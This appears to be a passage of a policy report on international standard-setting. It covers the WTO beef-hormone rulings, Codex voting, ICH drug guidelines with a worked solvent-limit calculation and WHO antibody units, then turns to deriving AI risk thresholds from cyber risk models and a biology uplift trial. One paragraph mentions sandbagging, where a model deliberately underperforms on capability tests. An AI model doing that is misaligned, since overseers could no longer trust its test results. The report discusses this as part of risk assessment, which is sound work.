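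The argument about misuse might have helped Europe's case more, but Europe had not assessed how often misuse happened or what harm it did. The judges found only one relevant paper, from a 1995 scientific conference, which set out a framework for studying the problem but did not apply it to actual cases.

The case of the hormone MGA shows that the duty to assess risks does not depend on an international standard. Codex had no standard for MGA. The United States and Canada had approved it but refused to give the panel their studies, which they said were confidential. Europe had only general evidence about related hormones, and the judges held that this did not amount to a risk assessment of MGA. Governments would therefore have gained little in this case by keeping Codex from setting a standard.

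Europe had also relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and argued that it was already a rule of general international law. The judges declined to decide whether it was, and held that either way the principle did not override the duty to assess risks. They saw precaution reflected in Article 5.7, which Europe had expressly chosen not to invoke. They added that a tribunal should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when people's lives are at stake.

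The Codex standard therefore had little legal effect in this case. No government had to adopt it, and Europe would have needed a risk assessment even without it. JECFA's scientific work probably mattered more than the vote in the Codex Commission, because it was among the strongest evidence that the residues were safe.

### The second case and the ruling of 2008

Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated by suspending trade concessions. Meanwhile, Europe gathered the missing evidence, relying on 17 studies conducted between 1998 and 2001 and three opinions from its own scientific committee. In 2003 it adopted a new directive that permanently banned oestradiol-17β for growth promotion and provisionally banned the other five hormones. It justified the provisional ban this time by citing insufficient evidence under Article 5.7. Europe then brought its own case, arguing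 that it now complied with the treaty and that the retaliation had to stop.

A new panel found in March 2008 that neither ban met the treaty's requirements. The Appellate Body reversed those findings in the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008), partly because of which scientists the panel had consulted.

The panel asked Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis whether Europe's risk assessment was adequate. Europe's case consisted largely of criticism of JECFA's methods and data, and both men had worked on JECFA's hormone evaluations. Boisseau, a JECFA member from 1987 to 2002, took part in its evaluations of all six hormones and chaired the 1999 meeting that reassessed the three natural ones. Boobis, a member from 1997 to 2006, was a joint rapporteur at that meeting and again in 2000, when JECFA evaluated MGA.

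The panel considered the experts' experience with JECFA an advantage, since they could explain its work better than anyone else. It also pointed out that scientists routinely review research that contradicts their own. Canada added that JECFA decides by consensus, so its conclusions did not belong to any individual, and that excluding its former members would make it very difficult to find experts in every field the panel needed.

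The appeal judges accepted that both men were highly qualified and saw nothing wrong with an expert holding strong views. But they thought anyone in this position would tend to defend JECFA's approach. They pointed to Boisseau, who was asked what evidence would show a danger from the meat. He said it would have to show that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were too high or that people were exceeding them. He was thus using JECFA's method to judge an assessment that rejected it. JECFA's use of consensus did not remove the concern, because a chairman and a rapporteur would be expected to have influenced the result and to identify with it. The judges held that the panel had denied Europe a fair hearing.

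The judges were less concerned about industry funding. They let stand the panel's dismissal of Europe's objection to Boobis's links with pharmaceutical companies. Europe had not shown that those companies were connected with makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones.

If an international AI body recruits most of the people who understand dangerous-capability tests, it may therefore leave few who could advise a tribunal when a government challenges one of its thresholds. Keeping some qualified people out of the original assessment would help.

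The ruling also addressed when evidence is "insufficient". JECFA had completed risk assessments for all the hormones under the provisional ban, and the panel used them as its benchmark. To show that the evidence was no longer sufficient, Europe would have needed a "critical mass" of new findings that called the fundamentals of existing knowledge into question.

The WTO appeal judges considered this too strict. The presumption in Article 3.2 protects a government that follows a standard, and it cannot be used against a government that has chosen more protection. JECFA's assessments were relevant evidence that scientists knew enough to estimate the risk, but they were not conclusive. Evidence that was sufficient when an international body made its assessment may become insufficient later. A government can rely on new findings from a qualified and respected source if they cast doubt on whether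 the older evidence still allows an objective assessment. The possibility of more research is not enough by itself, because more research is always possible.

One disputed finding, from a newer laboratory test, suggested that boys before puberty produce much less oestradiol than scientists had thought. If so, a given residue in meat would add proportionally more to the amount already in their bodies. Boobis accepted that the true levels were probably lower than earlier estimates, but he doubted they were as low as the first study had reported and said nobody had yet validated the test adequately. The panel had given the study little weight for the five provisionally banned hormones because it measured only oestradiol. The judges thought the panel should have looked further into the study's relevance, since uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels was one of Europe's reasons for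 refusing to set a safe intake for any of the six hormones.

The ruling also slightly relaxed the separation between science and policy. A government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may need to study questions that the international experts did not ask. This choice of protection level can therefore affect the scope and methods of a risk assessment, but it must not determine the result.

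The judges did not, however, decide whether the bans were lawful, because they found the panel's analysis too flawed and the facts too contested. Twenty years after the 1988 directive, the question was still open. The 1998 ruling remained in force, and the judges recommended that the parties start new proceedings to determine whether Europe's revised ban met the treaty's requirements.

### Did the link politicise Codex?

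*The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization* (1998), a law-journal article, warned that Codex and its two sister bodies might become more political. Trade disputes could now depend partly on their standards, so governments had more to win or lose in the drafting. A master's thesis by Thomas (2006), *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages Between the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, went further and listed the consequences in its subtitle as "politicization, deadlock, and dispute".

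When Codex adopts a limit, exporting countries gain useful evidence, and countries with bans have more to justify. Both therefore have reason to fight over a text they might otherwise have let pass. The hormone vote came only six months after the treaty took effect, and the 2012 ractopamine vote had an even narrower margin. *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, in Food Safety News, described the 2012 result as a win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge other countries' restrictions.

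But Codex was already political before 1995. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* discusses a Codex vote on four growth hormones. The vote took place under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, so the SPS Agreement did not cause it. According to the article, the Commission did not act solely on whether the hormones were safe. Its vote gave legitimacy to what Europeans called the "fourth criterion", under which a new farming technology must be needed as well as safe, effective and of good quality.

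The earlier case does not refute the criticism. The same article notes that Codex could help the GATT resolve disputes over food standards, and that the European side considered the result very important. Governments apparently saw a connection with trade before the treaty made it formal. This fits the view that trade interests pressured Codex, but it suggests that 1995 was less of a turning point.

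Another reply is that critics overestimated what a Codex standard could do. When Earthjustice complained that countries would have to adopt Codex standards in most situations, it was responding to the 1997 panel ruling. The Appellate Body rejected that reading five months later, and in 2008 it confirmed that a government does not bear a heavier burden of proof when it departs from a standard. Still, the delegates who voted in July 1995 could not have known how the judges would rule. Even under the Appellate Body's interpretation, a complaining government can use the assessment behind the limit as evidence, so it still has a reason to want the limit adopted.

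Growth promoters are also an unusual subject for Codex. Europe had banned the hormones long before the WTO existed, and it objected to such drugs for reasons beyond the safety of the meat. Two narrow votes on them cannot show whether disputes became more common across the hundreds of other substances Codex deals with. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the Commission voted, how long standards took to adopt and how often they stalled before and after 1995.

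The treaty seems to have raised the stakes of disagreements that already existed. It also made Codex's voting rule more important, because standards now had consequences in trade law but could still be adopted by a margin of four votes, as in 1995, or two, as in 2012. Before governments give an AI body's thresholds similar status, they should decide how large a majority is needed to adopt one. Once they know who would benefit from changing the rule, they will find it much harder to agree on a change.

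## How medicines regulators agree on common limits

Because medicines regulators write their common rules themselves, they mostly avoid receiving limits that their own governments voted against, as can happen to food authorities with Codex. In the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the agencies that approve medicines draft technical guidelines with the pharmaceutical industry, and each agency commits to applying them. ICH is a non-profit association under Swiss law and cannot force governments to apply its guidelines, so it relies on the agencies to keep that commitment.

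ICH guidelines cover the evidence behind an approval, such as how to run a clinical trial, how long to test a drug in animals and how pure a tablet must be. A company can then send the same data to several authorities, and each authority, not ICH, decides whether to approve the medicine.

### From three regions to 25 members

Regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan started ICH in April 1990. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), the most urgent problem was stability data, which show how long a medicine keeps. Each region had different requirements, so companies had to run separate studies. Common rules saved the companies money and spared some laboratory animals. Long-term toxicity studies in animals other than rodents, for example, went from twelve months to nine.

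Regulators gained the final say on ICH guidelines in 2012, when the ICH steering committee changed its rules. *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process* (Gaffney, 2012) described ICH as the second international harmonisation body that year to take steps to exclude industry.

A larger reform followed on 23 October 2015, when ICH became a legal association with an Assembly as its main decision-making body, and regulators from other countries could apply to join. It had eight members that year: the regulators of the three founding regions, those of Canada and Switzerland, and three industry associations. By June 2021 it had 18, including the regulators of Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator, reports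 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026.

### Five steps

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee, which includes regulators and industry, recommends proposals to the Assembly, which chooses among them. A working group of experts then takes each chosen topic through five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts draft a technical document | The working group's leads, from regulators and industry |
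| 2a | Members confirm that they agree on the document | Regulators and industry |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline for public comment | Regulators only |
| 3 | Regulators consult in their own countries, and the working group goes through the comments | Regulators run the consultation; the working group revises the text |
| 4 | The Assembly adopts the final guideline | Regulators only |
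| 5 | Each authority puts the guideline into its own rules | Each regulator |

The Assembly seeks consensus first. If that fails, only regulators may vote on a guideline, according to a presentation by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Industry can therefore argue and delay, but it cannot permanently block the regulators.

Industry probably has more influence at the start, because company scientists help to draft at Step 1 the text that regulators adopt at Step 4. Sometimes a company scientist has led the drafting. Frank Sistare, representing the American industry association PhRMA, was for a time the rapporteur (the expert who leads the scientific discussion) for a revision of ICH's guideline on cancer testing. Since the reform, each group also has a regulatory chair, who makes sure it follows the procedure and keeps to its timetable.

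### How much acetonitrile a medicine may contain

Drug makers use solvents to produce and purify their ingredients, and small amounts remain. ICH's *Impurities* (2024), the current version of guideline Q3C, limits these residues and sorts solvents into three classes. Manufacturers should avoid Class 1 solvents such as benzene, a known human carcinogen with a limit of 2 parts per million (ppm). They may use Class 2 solvents within limits. Class 3 solvents are less toxic, and manufacturers don't need to justify amounts of 50 milligrams a day or less.

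Acetonitrile is in Class 2, and the guideline uses it as an example. The calculation resembles JECFA's for ractopamine, but ICH multiplies the no-effect dose (NOEL) by a person's body weight and uses five uncertainty factors. ICH calls the result the permitted daily exposure, or PDE:

PDE = (NOEL × body weight) ÷ (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)

In a study of mice, the NOEL was 50.7 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. ICH assumes that a patient weighs 50 kg, which is deliberately low. The factors are:

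| Factor | What it allows for | Value for acetonitrile | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Differences between the test animal and people | 12 | The animals were mice |
| F2 | Differences between people | 10 | ICH uses 10 for every solvent |
| F3 | A short study | 5 | The study lasted 13 weeks |
| F4 | Especially severe harm, such as cancer or birth defects | 1 | The study found no severe toxicity |
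| F5 | A study with no harmless dose | 1 | The study did find one |

(50.7 × 50) ÷ (12 × 10 × 5 × 1 × 1) = 2,535 ÷ 600 ≈ 4.22 mg per day

The factor of 12 for mice comes from the ratio of surface area to body weight, which ICH uses to convert doses between species. Small animals have more surface area per kilogram than large ones. ICH treats surface area as proportional to weight to the power of 0.67, so surface area per kilogram is proportional to weight to the power of −0.33. For a 28 g mouse and a 50 kg person, surface area per kilogram differs by a factor of (50 ÷ 0.028)^0.33, or about 11.8. The same calculation for a 425 g rat gives about 4.8, which ICH rounds to 5.

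The values for F3 are conventions. ICH uses a factor of 1 for a rodent study of at least a year, 2 for six months, 5 for three months and 10 for anything shorter. If a one-year study in mice had found the same NOEL, the permitted exposure would have been about 21 mg a day instead of 4.22. These factors usefully give a company that wants a looser limit a reason to pay for a longer study, although a longer study may also find harm at a lower dose.

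ICH then converts the daily amount into a concentration that a laboratory can check:

Concentration in ppm = 1,000 × PDE in mg per day ÷ daily dose of the medicine in grams

ICH assumes a dose of 10 grams a day, more than most patients take of any medicine. Its table lists a PDE of 4.1 mg for acetonitrile, so the limit is 1,000 × 4.1 ÷ 10 = 410 ppm. If every ingredient contains less than 410 ppm of acetonitrile, the manufacturer can mix them in any proportion without further calculation, as long as the daily dose stays within 10 grams.

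A manufacturer that knows the real dose can add up the actual amounts instead. It must also show that it has reduced the solvent as far as is practical. ICH gives two versions of a medicine with a maximum dose of 5 grams a day:

| Ingredient | Amount per day | Acetonitrile, version A | Acetonitrile, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active drug | 0.3 g | 800 ppm = 0.24 mg | 800 ppm = 0.24 mg |
| Filler 1 | 0.9 g | 400 ppm = 0.36 mg | 2,000 ppm = 1.80 mg |
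| Filler 2 | 3.8 g | 800 ppm = 3.04 mg | 800 ppm = 3.04 mg |
| Whole medicine | 5.0 g | 728 ppm = 3.64 mg | 1,016 ppm = 5.08 mg |

Version A contains well over 410 ppm of the solvent but passes, because a patient would take in less than 4.1 mg a day. Version B exceeds both limits. Its maker can test the finished tablets, since some solvent may have evaporated during production, or find a way to remove more of it. In exceptional cases, the maker can ask a regulator to accept a higher level and explain why the benefits justify it.

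The worked example gives 4.22 mg, but the table of limits lists 4.1 mg. The difference of about 3% hardly matters to a patient, but a lawyer challenging the limit would ask about it. ICH had a more awkward problem with another solvent, ethylene glycol. In October 2018 it changed that limit to match a calculation published in 1997, and called the change a correction. A year later, after searching its archives, it restored the old limit. The background calculations were two decades old by then, which shows why a body that sets limits needs to keep complete records of how it reached them.

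ICH can also change a limit when better evidence arrives. Under a 1999 agreement, an expert group reviews new toxicity data, and it has since revised the exposure limits for several solvents, including tetrahydrofuran. PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, lists a further revision of Q3C among ICH's current topics.

Limits on leftover solvents in medicines are easy to agree on in one respect. ICH notes that the solvents have no therapeutic benefit, so the experts only have to settle how much is tolerable. The ability to find flaws in software, by contrast, helps both the people who repair systems and the people who attack them.

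### Do members apply what they agreed?

A regulator that wants to join ICH should already have implemented three guidelines: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on clinical trials. After joining, it has five years to implement five more, mainly on reporting side effects and on a common format for applications. It should adopt the rest as soon as it can.

Even established members can take more than a year to implement a small change. ICH adopted the latest version of Q3C on 24 January 2024, and the only change was a small addition about testing for volatile solvents. Health Canada's list of guidelines, *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, gives the implementation date as 27 June 2025, 17 months later.

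ICH has paid for several surveys of how well members implement the guidelines they have agreed to. For the early rounds, it hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which asked regulators and drug companies about the same guidelines. The researchers separately assessed whether a regulator says it has implemented a guideline, whether it has done so without unjustified changes, and whether its staff follow the guideline in practice. Only the third assessment would reveal a regulator that had published a guideline in full but still asked companies for extra studies.

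Regulators outside the ICH's founding group had adopted most of the 55 guidelines in its 2021 survey, according to *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021). The 2024 survey covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. All 19 authorities approached took part, as did 26 companies, or 70% of those approached. GMP Publishing's *ICH* summarises the finding as a strong level of implementation and adherence, with companies and authorities largely in agreement. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that adoption among newer members and observers had also risen since 2019.

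Regulators do not always implement the guidelines unchanged. RAPS's *ICH survey shows wide adoption of guidelines among* describes an earlier survey round in which observers had changed the guidelines most often and the founding and standing members least. Q1 and Q7 were among the guidelines with the most changes, although a regulator is supposed to implement both before joining. All the authorities considered their changes justified. Companies mostly agreed with the regulators' accounts but differed on some guidelines, such as those for the electronic exchange of data.

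Regulators report on themselves in these surveys, and they have a reason to give a good account, because ICH uses the results to decide who is eligible for election to its Management Committee. Asking companies as well provides a real check, though a company may hesitate to criticise an agency that will decide on its next product. Still, the two groups have different interests and their answers agree, which seems fairly good evidence that members apply most of the guidelines.

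The surveys do not measure whether patients are better off. Lembit Rägo, who heads an international council of medical science organisations, suggested in ICH's anniversary volume that ICH fund independent research on the effects of its guidelines. He described this as a move from decisions based on expert opinion to ones based more on evidence.

### A club of rich regulators and drug companies

Critics have long objected to ICH's origins. Regulators from three of the world's richest markets wrote the rules with the companies that sold patented medicines there, and the rules affected other countries that had no vote. Makers of generic drugs were not among the founders. RAPS's *ICH looks to increase transparency of its activities* called ICH "something of an opaque organization" because it published no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings.

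Membership also brought status. WHO used the term "stringent regulatory authority" for agencies whose judgement others could rely on, and it tied the definition to ICH membership, so for years an excellent regulator outside ICH could still not count as stringent. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that WHO proposed a new definition after ICH began admitting more countries.

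ICH essentially replies that it has changed. Regulators now decide alone at the most important points, generic manufacturers are represented, and ICH has published agendas, meeting reports and work plans since 2013. Egypt became the first African member (Citeline, *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*), and Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2025).

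Supporters also argue that poorer countries benefit from high standards even if they cannot meet them in full. Cathy Parker, a former Canadian representative, wrote that a regulator or manufacturer working towards an ICH guideline will reach a level it may never have thought possible. This argument may hold for clinical trials, where the guideline protects participants. It is less convincing for a small manufacturer that supplies one country and must now pay for the same tests as a multinational.

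Formal membership may also overstate how much has changed. In May 2021, the eight founding and standing members, out of 18 members in total, supplied 441 of the 759 experts in ICH's working groups, or 58%. Newer members supplied 29% and ordinary observers 8%. These experts write the first drafts, and an agency with a small staff can rarely spare a toxicologist for years of meetings. Local drug makers in newer member countries have no direct place in ICH and depend on their regulator's public consultation at Step 3.

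Some of the bargaining is also hard for outsiders to follow. ICH credits part of its success to evening meetings between delegations, well-timed coffee breaks and private conversations after hours. Most difficult negotiations probably work this way, but it favours delegations that are large, experienced and able to travel.

The criticism seems fair about ICH's early years and partly fair today. But the small founding group may be one reason ICH worked at all. Three regulators with similar resources and a shared problem produced nearly 30 guidelines in their first decade. But the countries that joined later had little say in the rules they had to implement to become members.

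### Units for things that cannot be weighed

The limits in Q3C depend on two competent laboratories being able to measure the same tablet and find about the same number of milligrams. For many biological products, measuring mass is not enough. Two samples of blood plasma can contain the same mass of antibodies, but one may block a virus far better than the other. Laboratories have to measure the effect itself, for instance by diluting the plasma until it no longer protects cells from infection. The result depends on the cells, the strain of virus and the details of the method.

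WHO deals with this by supplying a shared sample. A specialised laboratory prepares a large, uniform batch of the material and divides it into sealed glass ampoules. Laboratories in many countries test the ampoules with their own methods. WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization reviews the results and assigns each ampoule a number of International Units (IU). The number is arbitrary, much as the length of the metre once was, but everyone has to use the same one. Laboratories can then test their own samples alongside the standard and report the samples' strength relative to it.

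In December 2020 the committee adopted a standard for antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. The standard is pooled plasma from people who had recovered, and the committee assigned each ampoule 250 IU of neutralising activity. An ampoule dissolved in a quarter of a millilitre of water contains 1,000 IU per millilitre.

Suppose three laboratories test this standard and the same patient's plasma. Each reports how far it could dilute the material before losing half of the protective effect. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic:

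| Laboratory | Result for the standard | Result for the patient | Patient's result in IU per ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90 | 90 ÷ 200 × 1,000 = 450 |
| B | 800 | 400 | 400 ÷ 800 × 1,000 = 500 |
| C | 2,800 | 1,500 | 1,500 ÷ 2,800 × 1,000 ≈ 536 |

Before calibration, the highest result for the patient is about 17 times the lowest, and afterwards it is about 1.2 times the lowest. Laboratory C's method is much more sensitive than laboratory A's to both samples, so most of the difference cancels out.

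Real results rarely agree this closely. The method works only if a change of laboratory test affects the standard and the patient's sample in the same way, a property called commutability. If the patient caught a later variant of the virus, their antibodies may differ from those in the standard, and a laboratory that uses a different strain may get a different ratio. A shared reference test for AI models would have the same problem if new models worked very differently from the ones used to calibrate it.

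A unit also does not define a safe level. A doctor who learns that a patient has 500 IU of antibodies per millilitre can compare that figure with one from another country, but cannot tell from the figure alone whether the patient is protected. To find that out, researchers have to measure antibodies in large numbers of people and then record who falls ill.

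## Deriving an AI threshold from evidence

A score on an AI test, like a count of antibody units, does not show how much harm to expect. Researchers have begun to connect scores to harm for cyberattacks, with very wide margins of error. They have much less evidence for biological weapons, and less still for loss of control, in which people cannot stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

### From a harm to a test score

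Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate how much harm an AI model adds. A body that wants a limit must also decide how much added harm to tolerate and then work back to a score. The whole procedure looks like this:

1. Name the harm and the period, such as deaths or dollars lost per year.
2. Describe the path from the model to the harm: who uses the model, against whom, and what they have to do to succeed.
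3. Estimate how often the harm would happen without AI.
4. Estimate how much the model adds.
5. Decide how large an increase to tolerate.
6. Allow for uncertainty in the estimates.
7. Find the test score at which the increase reaches the limit.

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the harm is an attack that kills more than 50 people, and experts put its probability without AI at 0.1% a year, or one in a thousand. The authorities (whoever they should be) will tolerate an increase of 0.02 percentage points, to 0.12%. The model may then multiply the probability by at most

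1 + tolerated increase ÷ baseline = 1 + 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 1.2

Small increases can exceed this limit because the probability depends on both how many people try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If the model leads 10% more people to try and makes each attempt 10% more likely to succeed, the multiplier is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is over the limit.

The limit also depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.01%, the same tolerated increase would allow a multiplier of 3, and with a baseline of 1% it would allow only 1.02. The historical record is rarely enough to establish which baseline is right. After 30 years without such an attack, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability is below about 10%, which is a hundred times the figure in the example. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to support a bound of 0.1% from the record alone.

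The baseline also has to stay fixed. If each new model is allowed to raise the probability to 1.2 times its level with the previous model, ten models in a row could raise it about sixfold. But a baseline without AI is getting harder to observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, predicts that attackers will use AI in ways that are hard to spot, and that researchers will therefore struggle to identify attacks that did not involve it.

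To get from the multiplier to a score, experts can estimate the multiplier at several levels of ability. Suppose they gave these answers:

| Test score | Best estimate of the multiplier | Highest plausible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 2.50 |

If the authorities use the best estimates and interpolate linearly between the rows, the limit is a score of 64%. If they want even the highest plausible multiplier to stay within 1.2, the limit is 43%. They could also apply an uncertainty factor, as food safety regulators do. A factor of 2 would halve the tolerated increase, which lowers the permitted multiplier to 1.1 and puts the limit at 49%. All three limits come from the same evidence and differ only in how cautious the authorities want to be.

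### Nine models of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They broke the probability of success down by the stages an attacker must get through.

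The baseline figures came from threat reports, past cases and expert review. The team asked people to infer what AI adds from two public tests, rather than measuring it in an experiment. The tests were Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain stage if a given puzzle were the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve.

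Human experts answered these questions for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. This kind of procedure, called structured expert elicitation, aims to reduce overconfidence. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

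The human experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of those quantities spread further apart as the puzzles got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable models. Experts did not consistently give wider uncertainty ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. A different expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline figure, apparently without having taken the baseline into account.

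In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences multiply. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. With disagreement that large, a regulator could not tell whether a model's multiplier was above or below 1.2.

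With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. To explain the decreases, the simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The decreases also seem to be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The cyber models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which stages of an attack AI might make easier.

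The team tried to check the method by giving one cybersecurity reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This suggests a good reviewer can catch large errors in the baseline, but the check did not test the estimates of what AI adds. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues propose a better test, which is to publish predictions before someone runs an experiment and then compare them with the result.

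### Other attempts, and two harder risks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, and takes the difference. It then adds up the differences and multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, less than 1 if only vetted customers can use the model, and may be more than 1 if anyone can download and modify it. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how it is released.

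Anterola and colleagues use a baseline for cybercrime of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that baseline. If AI raised worldwide cybercrime by 0.2%, it would add $1 billion a year, but the increase would be undetectable because the total is known only to within a factor of ten. Most of the other inputs are even less certain. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of attempts, the probabilities of success and the release factors themselves and call them illustrative.

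Jackson and colleagues criticise most current models for treating their inputs as independent. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too, and ten inputs form 45 pairs that may be related. They describe an alternative called a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it. It can include defences and give the probability that harm exceeds a limit. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other. It also needs many probabilities, and someone may have to supply 1,024 of them for a single item affected by ten yes-or-no factors.

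For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach as for cyberattacks and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit.

Loss of control raises a more basic problem. Without AI its probability would be zero, so no multiple of that baseline can reach 0.02%. The authorities would have to limit the probability itself, and experts would have to estimate it from scratch. Murray and colleagues believe their method can be adapted to this risk, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

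*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses two qualitative methods. In the first, analysts map who is supposed to control a system and look for ways that control could become unsafe. In the second, they look for dangers that build up from ordinary variations in how people work, without any single failure. Both methods can help an operator choose safeguards, but neither gives a probability to compare with a limit.

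Tests may also underestimate a model's ability because the testers did not draw it out fully or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Underestimation would make every scenario that uses the scores look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other input once a risk model includes it.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the rate of AI progress, establish its usual trend and check whether a new model departs from it. This doesn't require estimating harm, so regulators could do it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. It would detect a sudden acceleration but not show how dangerous it was.

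### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial can directly measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

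The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked without guidance. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

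| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Core tasks, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant difference on its main question. Because so few people finished, the team added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, which suggested a modest benefit from AI. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

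The estimate of 1.42 is above the illustrative limit of 1.2, but its interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made novices less successful, to 2.62, which would mean that it more than doubled their success. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two in three chance that the true ratio is above 1.2. A regulator could hardly use that result to block a model or to declare it safe.

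A larger trial would narrow the interval, but by the standard formula, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-fold rise in completion, from 6.6% to 7.9%. Each participant would need a place in a laboratory for eight weeks.

Even an exact figure of 1.42 would not show whether AI had exceeded the limit, because the figure measures success at a task and the limit applies to the probability of an attack. If an attack required three tasks and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. But if novices accounted for only a tenth of the original risk, and AI made their attacks 1.42 times as likely without helping anyone else, the total risk would rise by a factor of only 1.04. The same result per task could therefore mean a risk multiplier above or below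 1.2.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. It could not show whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting the effect of AI separately for different kinds of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use the same information more effectively. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more. The article also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer studies and laboratory trials.

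Later models may help novices more than those of mid-2025 did, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial. The team consulted the Forum on parts of the design, but the Forum had no authority over it.

### Why a model is not like a food additive

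JECFA could divide a harmless dose of ractopamine by 50 because a larger dose had a larger effect. It is unclear what would count as a dose of an AI model. In the Boston trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to complete the cell task, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship.

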